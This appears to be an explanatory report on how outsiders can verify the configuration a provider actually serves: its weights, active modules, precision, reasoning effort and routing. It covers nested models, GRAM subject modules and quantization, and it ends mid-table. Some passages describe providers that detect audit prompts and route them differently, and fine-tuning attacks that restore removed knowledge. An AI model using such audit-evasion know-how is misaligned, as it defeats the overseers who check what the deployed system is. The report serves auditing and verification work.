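# Verifying Which Capability Configuration a Deployed AI Model Is Running

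## What a configuration is and who needs to check it

Verifying a model's configuration means finding out how an AI service was running its model when it produced a given answer. A company that trains a large language model gets a very large file of numbers that it can run in many ways. It can use the whole network or leave parts out, keep the numbers at full precision or round them, let the model reason at length before it answers or hardly at all, put filters around it, or send some requests to a different model. Each choice can change what the service is able to do. Customers see almost none of this. They send text to a server under a model name, get text back, and rely on the provider, the company that runs the model and answers requests, to tell them what happened in between.

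Different parties want to check a provider's claim about which configuration is running. A customer wants the model it pays for, and a regulator or auditor wants to know whether the safety tests on file apply to the system now in use. The provider's own engineers also need checks because they can break a service without noticing. Any of them may act as the verifier, the party that checks the claim.

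### How a language model produces an answer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the server turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights, which are numbers that were set during training and stay the same between requests. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit indicates a better continuation of the text so far. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end.

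Picking is where chance comes in. The server turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature decides how strongly the high scores win. At temperature T, a token i with logit ℓᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the server picks the token with the higher logit 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0.

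The random-looking numbers used in the draw are computed from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers every time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in most current serving software. The server uses the seed to draw a noise value gᵢ for each possible token, then picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The same logits, temperature and seed therefore always produce the same token.

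The logits themselves also vary slightly between runs. A computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though the top-scoring token was taken at every step. Two different answers to the same question are therefore not a sign that anyone changed the configuration.

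### What belongs to a configuration

A capability configuration is the full set of choices that determines what a served model can do. It includes the weights, the active sub-networks, and the precision (the number of bits used for each number). It also includes the reasoning effort (how much intermediate reasoning the model produces before answering), any adapters (small sets of extra weights added to the main ones), the routing of requests between models, including fallback to a weaker one, and safeguards such as input and output filters.

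Karvonen and colleagues use a similar concept, a "specification" that consists of the architecture and weights, the precision, the sampling settings and the seed. They include the seed because they want to reproduce one particular answer. A capability configuration leaves out the seed, which doesn't affect what a model can do, and adds routing and safeguards.

The definition of a configuration has no sharp boundary, and people include different settings depending on what they are worried about. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents a method for catching providers who swap one model for another, treats a change in temperature or reasoning effort as a legitimate adjustment that an audit should not flag. That is sensible for someone worried about getting the wrong base model, but anyone checking what the service can do has to count reasoning effort, because a model allowed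 to reason more usually gives better answers.

Does the model's name settle all this? It does not. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its models had got worse, although the names had stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
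- From March 26 a bug threw away the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, told the model to be brief. One evaluation later put the cost of that line at 3%.

None of the three changes altered the model weights. They also didn't apply to developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, so for some weeks the same model name referred to at least two configurations at once.

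A hash of the weight file seems to be a more reliable identifier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. A provider can therefore publish the hash without revealing anything about the file's contents, and anyone who gets hold of the file later can confirm that it is the same one.

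But the hash covers only the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights", one with stricter safeguards than the other, so both would have the same weight hash.

Digital signatures tie a statement to whoever made it. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for a particular text, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that text and no other. A signed note that reads "16 bits" proves that the holder of the key signed those words, but doesn't show what the server did.

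### An example with 32 configurations

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with four modules, small sub-networks that the operator can include in the computation or leave out. The modules separately hold knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. A provider could sell such a model either at 16 bits per weight or in a cheaper version with the weights rounded to 8 bits. Four optional modules and two precisions would give 2^4 × 2 = 32 configurations.

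The provider tells a customer that it gets 16-bit precision with the cybersecurity module off. This description is incomplete because each of the other three modules could be on or off. Eight of the 32 configurations fit it. Of the other 24, eight have only the wrong precision, eight have only the cybersecurity module wrongly on, and eight are wrong on both counts.

A weight hash does not help the customer much here. The module switches are outside the weight file, so all 16 module settings share one hash. At best, the hash distinguishes the 16-bit file from the 8-bit file, and it can't do even that if the server rounds the weights while loading the model.

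Everyday use will not reveal much about the configuration either. Roland and colleagues found that switching on several modules did not degrade the model's performance, so a customer who asks ordinary questions has no reason to notice that the cybersecurity module is on.

### Matching the declaration and matching the tests

The declared configuration is what the provider says it runs, the served configuration is what produced a given answer, and the evaluated configuration is what somebody tested before release. A verifier can check whether the served configuration matches the declared one or the evaluated one, and either match can hold without the other. Suppose the provider ran all its safety tests at 16 bits with every module off. If the customer's server has the cybersecurity module off and the virology module on, as promised, the provider has kept its promise but tested a different configuration.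 If the tests instead covered the 8-bit version with all modules on, and the provider secretly serves that version, the test results apply to what the customer gets even though the provider has broken its promise.

Customers mostly care whether the running configuration matches the declared one, while anyone who relies on a safety report cares whether it matches the one that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to establish the match with the tests among the standard errors of an audit. An auditor examines a test setup and treats it as a stand-in for the live system without showing that the two are the same or will stay the same. Small changes are enough to invalidate the inference, and the paper mentions a new tool, a looser filter threshold, a different safety classifier, and routing rules that apply only to some users or at certain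 times of day.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them appeared on LMArena, a site that ranks models by letting people vote between pairs of answers. Willison (2025) reproduces the site's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had broken no explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the company put "Experimental" in the entry's name but did not mention that the results were not those of the freely available model. Readers who chose the public model because of that ranking were relying on a test of a different version.

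Developers can close part of this gap by labelling their results. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes which of the two it evaluated in each section. The reader then knows what the tests covered but still has to find out what the server is running.

### Faults, savings and staged audits

Some mismatches are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, starting on August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so users whose requests had gone to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual.

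A separate fault arose because two steps that should have agreed on the most likely next token ran at different precisions, one at 16 bits and the other at 32. As a result, the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and the attempt to fix this exposed a deeper bug. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to diagnose the problem despite having full access to their own machines, because their benchmarks did not detect the damage and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but nobody outside the company could check that.

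Other mismatches save the provider money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider advertises and bills for one model but answers with another, perhaps a smaller model from the same family or a version with rounded weights. If the provider sends a share p of requests to the real model and the rest to the cheaper one, the substitution gets harder to detect as p approaches 1. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may also reroute requests because the right model is overloaded, which is a more innocent motive but still leaves the customer unaware of the switch.

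The best evidence that substitution occurs comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (each a reseller's offer of one named model), and 11 of them, or 45.83%, failed a check of the model's characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The 24 endpoints belong to just three resellers, which the researchers picked for popularity and range, so the results are weak evidence about established providers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a performance gap shows that the service differs from the original but not why. They add that even a match with another specific model supports a charge of substitution without proving it or establishing intent.

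The hardest case is a provider that treats the auditor differently from everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe a scenario to defend against, in which the provider compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends anything that looks like an audit to the genuine model, and sends ordinary traffic to a cheaper one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) makes the same point about fairness audits, where an auditor who sees only the answers from the provider's audit interface cannot know whether the underlying model produced them.

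The cause of a mismatch determines which evidence is useful. If the mismatch is accidental, an honest provider's records help, since the provider also wants to find the fault. If the provider is cutting costs, the verifier needs enough samples of ordinary traffic. If the provider may be behaving differently during audits, the samples must also look like ordinary traffic, or the verifier needs evidence other than the model's answers.

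### What the verifier can see

Writers on auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box and white-box have fairly stable meanings, but grey-box does not. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean the serving logs and system prompts without any of the internals. An auditor with "grey-box access" could have either, so it is safer to name what the verifier can access.

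| The verifier has | Who typically has it | Use in the 32-configuration example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Any user; a regulator called in from outside | Ask cybersecurity questions and see whether the model can answer | Whether a refusal comes from a missing module or from a filter |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some APIs | Look for the small shifts that rounding causes | Whether the provider returned the true numbers |
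| Logs | The provider; an auditor by agreement | Read off the recorded precision and module settings | Whether the record is true |
| Weights | The provider; rarely an outside auditor | Run all 32 configurations and learn how each behaves | Which one the servers run |
| The machine itself | The provider | Inspect what is loaded and running | Whether this machine answered the request |

The model's text output is the only evidence every customer gets, and it is weak evidence, partly because some providers cheat and partly because honest services vary so much. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this variation the central obstacle because a model can be legitimately deployed in many ways, so a verifier who compares a service with a single reference copy may accuse an honest provider.

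Token probabilities carry more information, but customers often cannot get them. A March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, Cohere returned one, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. By then, several major providers had also removed or restricted a control they once offered, after researchers showed that it could be used to reconstruct the full set of logits. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold such numbers, which can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

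Holding a model's weights is nearly the strongest position for learning what the model can do, but it does not show that those weights, with those settings, are the ones that answer customers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest involves a few weeks of work with API access, logits and some internal information, and was the peak of current practice in January 2026. Starting at the second level, their list of methods includes building a statistical signature of the audited model to confirm that it is the deployed one. Hardware attestation, in which the machine produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, appears at the fourth level, which they judge not yet feasible.

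## Switching parts of a network on and off

A developer can train a network so that a provider can later shrink it or remove a subject from it without changing the weight file. Nested networks hold several model sizes inside one another, and the provider picks a size to save time or money. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the design behind the earlier example with 32 configurations, let the provider leave out the modules that a user should not have.

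Both designs change the feed-forward block, which is part of every layer in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by one table of weights to get a longer list, pushes most of the negative entries towards zero, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. Researchers call the entries of the longer list neurons.

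### Smaller networks inside a larger one

*MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, describes a model in which the smaller versions use only the first neurons of each feed-forward block. The block of version i computes

Tᵢ(x) = σ(x · W₁[0:mᵢ]ᵀ) · W₂[0:mᵢ]

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, W₁ and W₂ are the two weight tables, σ is the function that suppresses negative values, and [0:mᵢ] means "keep only the first mᵢ rows". In the paper's largest language model, the full block has 6,144 neurons, and the three smaller versions use the first 3,072, 1,536 and 768. All four use the same attention weights.

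At each step, the training program picks one of the four widths at random, runs a batch of text through that version, and updates only the weights that version uses. Every version includes the first 768 neurons, so they are trained at every step, while the last 3,072 are only in the full model and are trained in a quarter of the steps. This pushes the most useful computations into the first neurons.

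The researchers compared each version with a model of the same size they trained separately. They measured the average score on 25 English-language tasks and the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the word that comes next.

| Neurons per block | Parameters | Loss, nested | Loss, separate | Score, nested | Score, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 582M | 2.987 | 3.017 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
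| 1,536 | 620M | 2.934 | 2.971 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| 3,072 | 696M | 2.886 | 2.910 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| 6,144 | 850M | 2.843 | 2.840 | 44.9 | 44.5 |

According to the abstract, the nested model has a better loss at every extracted size, but at full size the separate model is very slightly better. The paper has no error bars because repeating the training was too expensive, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence. The table does support the conclusion that nesting reduces quality little, if at all. However, training the nested model took as much computing time as training all four separate models combined.

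The developer can get many more model sizes from one file. The width can differ from layer to layer, so 16 layers with four possible widths give 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, networks. Training covers only the four networks with the same width throughout. The researchers found that networks with mixed widths also work well if the width grows gradually towards the later layers, with losses close to the curve through the four trained sizes.

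The nested versions also resemble one another. Given the same opening text, the smaller versions predicted the same next token as the full model up to 11.5% more often than separately trained small models did. This is useful to developers because a small model can then draft text that the large one rarely has to correct. It also makes verification harder, because a provider that secretly serves the small version will produce answers closer to the full model's.

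### Nested models in use

Google released a model of this kind, Gemma 3n, in June 2025. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, describe a larger model, E4B, that contains a smaller one, E2B. Developers can download either, or create an intermediate size by setting each layer to between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons and skipping some layers. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, the inner model can answer requests without activating the rest. The launch did not include switching between the two while the model is running, but Sanseviero and Ballantyne say the design allows it.

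A model's name doesn't show whether it is nested. Google also uses the names E2B and E4B in its newer Gemma 4 family. In that family's model card, the "E" stands for "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out large lookup tables.

mistral.rs' *MatFormer and elastic model sizing*, the documentation of a program for running models, shows how small the switch is in practice. The operator starts the server with the full E4B model and adds two settings: the location of a file that lists the available slices, and the name of the slice to load, such as "E2B". If the operator leaves these out, the program loads the default slice. Anyone who knows only that the server was started with the E4B file can't tell which model answers.

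Nvidia has applied nesting to larger models that reason before they answer. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that contains a 9-billion and a 6-billion version. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that contains a 23-billion and a 12-billion version. The single file takes up 58.9 GB, against an estimated 126.1 GB for three separate files. Scores depend on which version is running. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three versions score 72.1, 69.8 and 57.4 from largest to smallest, and on the mathematics problems of AIME 2025 they score 88.5, 85.6 and 78.5.

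Taghibakhshi and colleagues also switch versions in the middle of a response. Over a wide range, they got the best trade-off between speed and accuracy when the 23-billion-parameter version wrote the reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter version wrote the final answer. Compared with the usual practice of running one fixed model and cutting its reasoning short, switching versions between the two phases raised accuracy by up to 16% and reduced delay by a factor of up to 1.9. An answer produced this way has no single model size, so a record that lists one size per answer would be wrong.

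*HydraLLM* (2026) converts an existing model into one whose width the operator can set at runtime by choosing the number of active attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). The attention, feed-forward, input and output widths all scale with that number.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

A size switch weakens a model generally. Roland and colleagues wanted to remove only particular subjects, so that a virology laboratory could use a model with knowledge of virology while the public gets one without it. The baseline is data filtering, training a model from scratch on text that leaves the subject out. A provider that wants five profiles needs five training runs with data filtering, but GRAM is meant to produce all five from one run.

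Each layer keeps a large feed-forward block, the core, and gains a small extra block for each restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of the blocks that are switched on:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

In this formula, h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core, E₂ onwards are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. If there are four modules and only the first is on, m is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in). Ablating a module means setting its mᵢ to 0, which removes its term from the sum.

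This would achieve nothing if virology knowledge were spread through the whole network, as it is after ordinary training. GRAM therefore uses the subject label of each batch of text to decide which weights the batch may change. In the main experiment the rules were these:

- A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module, and updates the rest of the network only half the time, at random.
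- A batch of general text runs through the core. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in, and training then updates that module as well as the core.

General training occasionally includes a module so that the core learns to work with any combination of modules. In a smaller experiment, a model trained without this step performed noticeably worse on general text whenever a module was on.

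Half of the virology batches still update the core, so the core has been trained on some virology even when the module is switched off. Roland and colleagues chose this deliberately, because blocking all such updates makes the modules worse at their own subjects, while allowing all of them leaves much more of the restricted knowledge in the core.

### How completely the knowledge goes

Roland and colleagues express results as a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training, and fit a curve to the points:

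L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. To score another model on virology, they look up the step at which the ordinary model had the same virology loss and divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and the ablated model only does as well as it did at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.60.

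Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a low ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. If loss falls with the 0.1 power of the number of steps, a ratio of 0.60 means a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's, not a 40% drop in ability. The ratio also shouldn't be expected to reach zero, because any model that has learned English can predict some of a virology paper from general knowledge of the language, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

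The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, got their own modules.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

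The last column covers an attack in which someone briefly trains the model on a few examples of the removed topic to restore the knowledge. MaxEnt, a method for making a finished model forget, fails this test almost completely, while GRAM resists the attack as well as filtering does. Roland and colleagues also gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. In the model's continuation, the boy meets a small alien when the alien module is on and finds tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

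The second test, which was closer to real use, trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects with a fifth of the training compute. With its module fully on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens from a removed subject again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

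Nobody has perfect subject labels for trillions of words, so another test, on a 400-million-parameter model, used data with half the labels missing. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model learns any virology in it. GRAM runs unlabelled text through all the modules and updates everything. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM with all modules switched off, and 0.85 for filtering.

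This is the most striking result in the paper because GRAM beats the method it was supposed to imitate. The suggested reason, which Roland and colleagues have not tested directly, is that once labelled virology text has made a module specialize, unlabelled virology text mostly changes the same module. They had to shrink the modules to make the method work here, and they measured only the version with every module off, so the test doesn't show how good the shrunken modules were at their own subjects.

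Roland and colleagues tested whether the separation survives in larger models by training seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones, and keeping only virology in each. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but some of that improvement comes from the test's set-up, because the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every size, a shrinking share of the training data. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicts, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their training procedure.

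Five billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Roland and colleagues write that the trend suggests GRAM's advantages persist in frontier models, but they have not verified this at that scale or in a production setting. They measured only loss, not whether a model could carry out a harmful task. Their models had also not gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse requests, and this stage could weaken or strengthen the separation. Some subjects may also overlap too much with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate them. GRAM is therefore a promising design with good evidence at small scale, but it is not yet a reason to trust a provider that says a commercial model has no knowledge of virology.

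### Stopping early, using fewer experts and adding adapters

With early exit, the server stops after some of the layers and computes the next-token scores from the intermediate result. Easy tokens might need only half the layers and hard ones all of them, so the depth can change from token to token. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) describes a design well suited to early exit, a stack in which each small model passes its output to a larger one. A single pass through the stack yields scores at every size. Stopping early saves the provider money on every token, and the setting that controls it may be just a confidence threshold.

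Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each of their layers contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For each token, a small trained network called a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. A provider can run fewer experts per token or give the router fewer to choose from. Taghibakhshi and colleagues give the router fewer. They rank experts by how much each adds to its layer's output when the router picks it, and keep only the top-ranked experts in the smaller versions of their model. The 30-billion-parameter version uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, and the 12-billion-parameter version uses 2 billion. GRAM's modules differ from experts because the operator chooses which ones run, and that choice applies to every token.

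Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add a correction BA to an existing weight table W, where B and A are narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, a full table had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10.2 million. Its adapter had a width, or rank, of about 128, so it needed only 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) entries, about 1 million. A server can keep one copy of the main model and choose a different adapter for each customer.

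Roland and colleagues tested adapters as an alternative to GRAM by training a model without the restricted subjects and then training one adapter for each subject. At 800 million parameters, the adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one was on. Performance generally dropped when several were on at once, and with half the labels missing, adapters did no better than filtering. The researchers also built GRAM's modules as adapters and found little change, so GRAM's advantage seems to come from the training procedure rather than the shape of the modules.

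### One file, many profiles

With all these switches, a verifier has much the same problem as in the 32-configuration example, where the weight hash could not show which modules were on. The 800-million-parameter GRAM model has about a billion weights with its four modules, or 2 GB at 16 bits each, while four bits are enough to record which modules are on. Inspecting the weights in the machine's memory may not help either, because an operator who needs the virology module for one user has good reason to keep it loaded while the server answers others.

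Even "on" and "off" are not always adequate descriptions. Roland and colleagues replaced the 1 or 0 for a single module with a weight t anywhere between them:

h_out = core(x) + t · aux(x)

Here aux is the module and x is the layer's input. As t increased from 0 to 1, performance on the module's subject rose steadily from its ablated level to about that of the ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat. A provider could use this to give a customer partial access. It could also run a supposedly disabled module at t = 0.3, and general questions would not reveal this. A useful record therefore has to include the value of t. It should also confirm that the value applied in every layer, because each of the model's 24 layers has its own copy of every module, and a software fault that missed a few layers would create an untested configuration.

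The fine-tuning results are less reassuring for a hosted model because they concern an attacker who has the model without the module and tries to rebuild the missing knowledge. The provider still has the module and can switch it back on by changing a 0 to a 1. An intruder who gains control of the serving software can do the same.

Deleting the module is safer than switching it off. Roland and colleagues suggest this for models whose weights the developer publishes, and a provider could do the same on servers that never need to handle the module's subject. The smaller file has its own hash, and a verifier who can tie that hash to the running server knows the module is absent, whatever the settings are. Adapters make this easier because they can stay in separate files that the provider never copies to the machine. A provider can also merge an adapter into the main weights, which changes their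 hash.

Deletion gives up the main attraction of GRAM, which is serving many profiles from one loaded model. To keep doing that, a provider has to set the switch for each request, and hardware attestation that covers only the files loaded at startup would not verify those settings.

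## Changing numerical precision in service

A provider can also keep the whole network active but round its numbers to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Quantization saves memory and often time, but it adds a small error to every calculation. Some servers can change the precision from one token to the next.

### Rounding one weight

The simplest method replaces each weight w with a whole number q that fits into b bits:

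q = round(w / s), where s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here max|w| is the largest absolute value in a group of weights, and s is the step between neighbouring values. The server stores q for each weight and s once per group, and multiplies the two when it needs the weight.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1. At 8 bits, s is 1/127, so the server stores a weight of 0.37 as q = round(46.99) = 47 and restores it as 47/127, or about 0.370. At 4 bits, s is 1/7, so the server stores the same weight as q = round(2.59) = 3 and restores it as 3/7, or about 0.429, which is 16% too high.

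A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4. Real files are somewhat larger. If every 128 weights share a 16-bit step size, these step sizes add about 1 GB to this model, and developers often leave some tables at higher precision. According to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), 4-bit rounding shrinks a 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 GB to about 10 GB, compared with the 7 GB that four bits per weight would give.

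The number of bits doesn't fully determine the rounding. Whole-number formats space their values evenly, while floating-point formats use some bits for a number's size and others for its digits, which gives small numbers finer steps. The most common 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) stores 0.37 as 0.375, slightly worse than the 8-bit whole number does. But it can store a weight of 0.003 as about 0.0029 if the server first multiplies the weights by 256 to fit the format's range, whereas the whole-number method rounds that weight to zero. Two providers that both advertise "8-bit" can therefore run models with different rounding errors.

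### Weights, activations and stored attention

Many servers round only the weights, storing them at 4 bits and expanding them to 16 just before each multiplication. This helps when the server handles one request at a time, because the chip then spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* collects measurements in which 4-bit weights made a model 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast in this situation. With 256 requests at once they brought no gain, although that result comes from a single model. A busy chip spends its time on arithmetic, which is still done at 16 bits.

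A server can also round the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These differ for every request, so the server either fixes the step size in advance or computes a new one for each token. Computing it for each token is more accurate but takes time. When weights and activations are both in FP8, the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that the peak speed of recent chips in this mode is up to twice the 16-bit rate. Smaller weights also free memory for more requests.

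Much of that memory goes to the KV cache, where the server saves what the attention step needs from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute it. If a model has 32 layers and saves 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 GB of cache at 16 bits per number, and half that at 8 bits.

The cache can have a different precision from the weights, so a provider's promise of 16-bit weights doesn't cover the cache. Karvonen and colleagues treat an FP8 cache and rounded weights as separate deviations. *The Price of Precision* (2026) describes a server that lowers the precision of the weights but keeps the cache at 16 bits.

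### Several precisions in one file

A server can switch precision by keeping two copies of the model in memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, a 16-bit and an 8-bit copy together need 210 GB, 50% more than the 16-bit copy alone. The server could instead keep only the 16-bit copy and round the weights to 8 bits as it uses them, but it would still have to fetch all 16 bits of every weight and would lose much of the speed advantage of 8-bit weights.

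Nesting avoids both problems. *Matryoshka Quantization* (Nair, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the leading bits of a whole number are a coarser version of it. Suppose the 8-bit codes from 0 to 255 cover the weights from −1 to 1. The weight 0.37 gets the code 175, or 10101111 in binary. A server that reads all eight bits recovers 0.373. If it reads only the first four, 1010, the code could be anything from 160 to 175, and the middle of that range gives a weight of about 0.314. With only the first two bits, it gets 0.251.

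Cutting bits off an ordinary 8-bit model works badly below 4 bits, because its codes weren't chosen to work when shortened. Nair and colleagues train a model so that its 8-bit codes also work when cut to 4 or 2 bits. They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, rounding only its feed-forward blocks. At 16 bits, the model averaged 74.4 on a set of tasks. At 2 bits, it averaged 68.3 with their training method and 35.8 when cut down from an ordinary 8-bit version. Layers can also use different precisions, so a single bit width may not describe the whole model.

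Kleinegger, Crnčević and Alistarh (2026), in *MatGPTQ*, get a similar result without training. For each weight in a finished model, their program picks the 8-bit code with the smallest weighted error across several precisions. This takes about 35 minutes on one graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At 16 bits, that model averages 77.0 on their tests.

| Bits | One nested file | A separate file for each precision | Ordinary 8-bit file, cut down |
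|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | – |
| 6 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 |

Nesting barely reduces performance here, and the model's performance drops little until it reaches 3 bits. Kleinegger and colleagues also rebuilt the method of Nair and colleagues, whose code is not public, and applied it to the attention weights as well. The 3-bit version scored only 49.7. A competing group's reconstruction may perform worse than the original, but the result suggests that the earlier figures depended partly on not applying the method to the attention weights.

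The operator can load only the first few bits of each weight, or load all eight bits and change how many are used while the model is generating text. In the second case, the file, its hash and the contents of the chip's memory are the same at every precision.

Park, Hyun and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Precision LLM*, build the nested file in the opposite direction, starting with a 3-bit model and adding one bit at a time. They store the first bit of every weight together, then the second bit of every weight, and so on, so the chip reads only the bits it needs.

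Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *NestedFP*, do the same for floating-point numbers. Nearly all weights in the models they examined lie between −1.75 and 1.75, so one bit of the 16-bit format is always zero for these weights. Dropping this bit makes room to split each weight into two bytes, one of which is a valid FP8 number. The server reads only that byte in 8-bit mode and combines both in 16-bit mode to recover the exact weight. Layers with larger weights run at 16 bits even in 8-bit mode. In Phi-4, these make up 8.75% of the layers that the method covers.

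### Swapping layers under load

*MorphServe* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) changes the precision of one layer at a time. Before the service starts, it measures how much the output changes when each layer runs at low precision, and ranks the layers by that change. The server keeps versions of every layer at several precisions in the machine's main memory. When requests wait too long or the KV cache fills up, it copies a 4-bit version over the least sensitive 16-bit layer on the chip, which takes about 6 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The freed space goes to the cache, so the server can accept more requests. It restores the 16-bit layer when the load falls.

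All this can happen partway through an answer, so early tokens may come from the full model and later ones from a mixture. *FlexQuant* (2025) also switches precision from token to token and reports a 1.3-fold speedup. In *AutoEMatic* (2026), requests handled together can use different precisions in the same layer, so two customers can get different configurations from the same chip at the same time.

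The measured gains are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, chips and baselines.

| System | What it switches | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Whole model, 3 to 8 bits | 8.4 GB, against 29.9 GB for six separate copies | Single multiplications 1.56 to 4.67 times as fast as at 16 bits on a desktop chip |
| Kleinegger and colleagues | Whole model, 2 to 8 bits | 8 GB for 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 3.5 times as fast as at 16 bits, with few requests at once |
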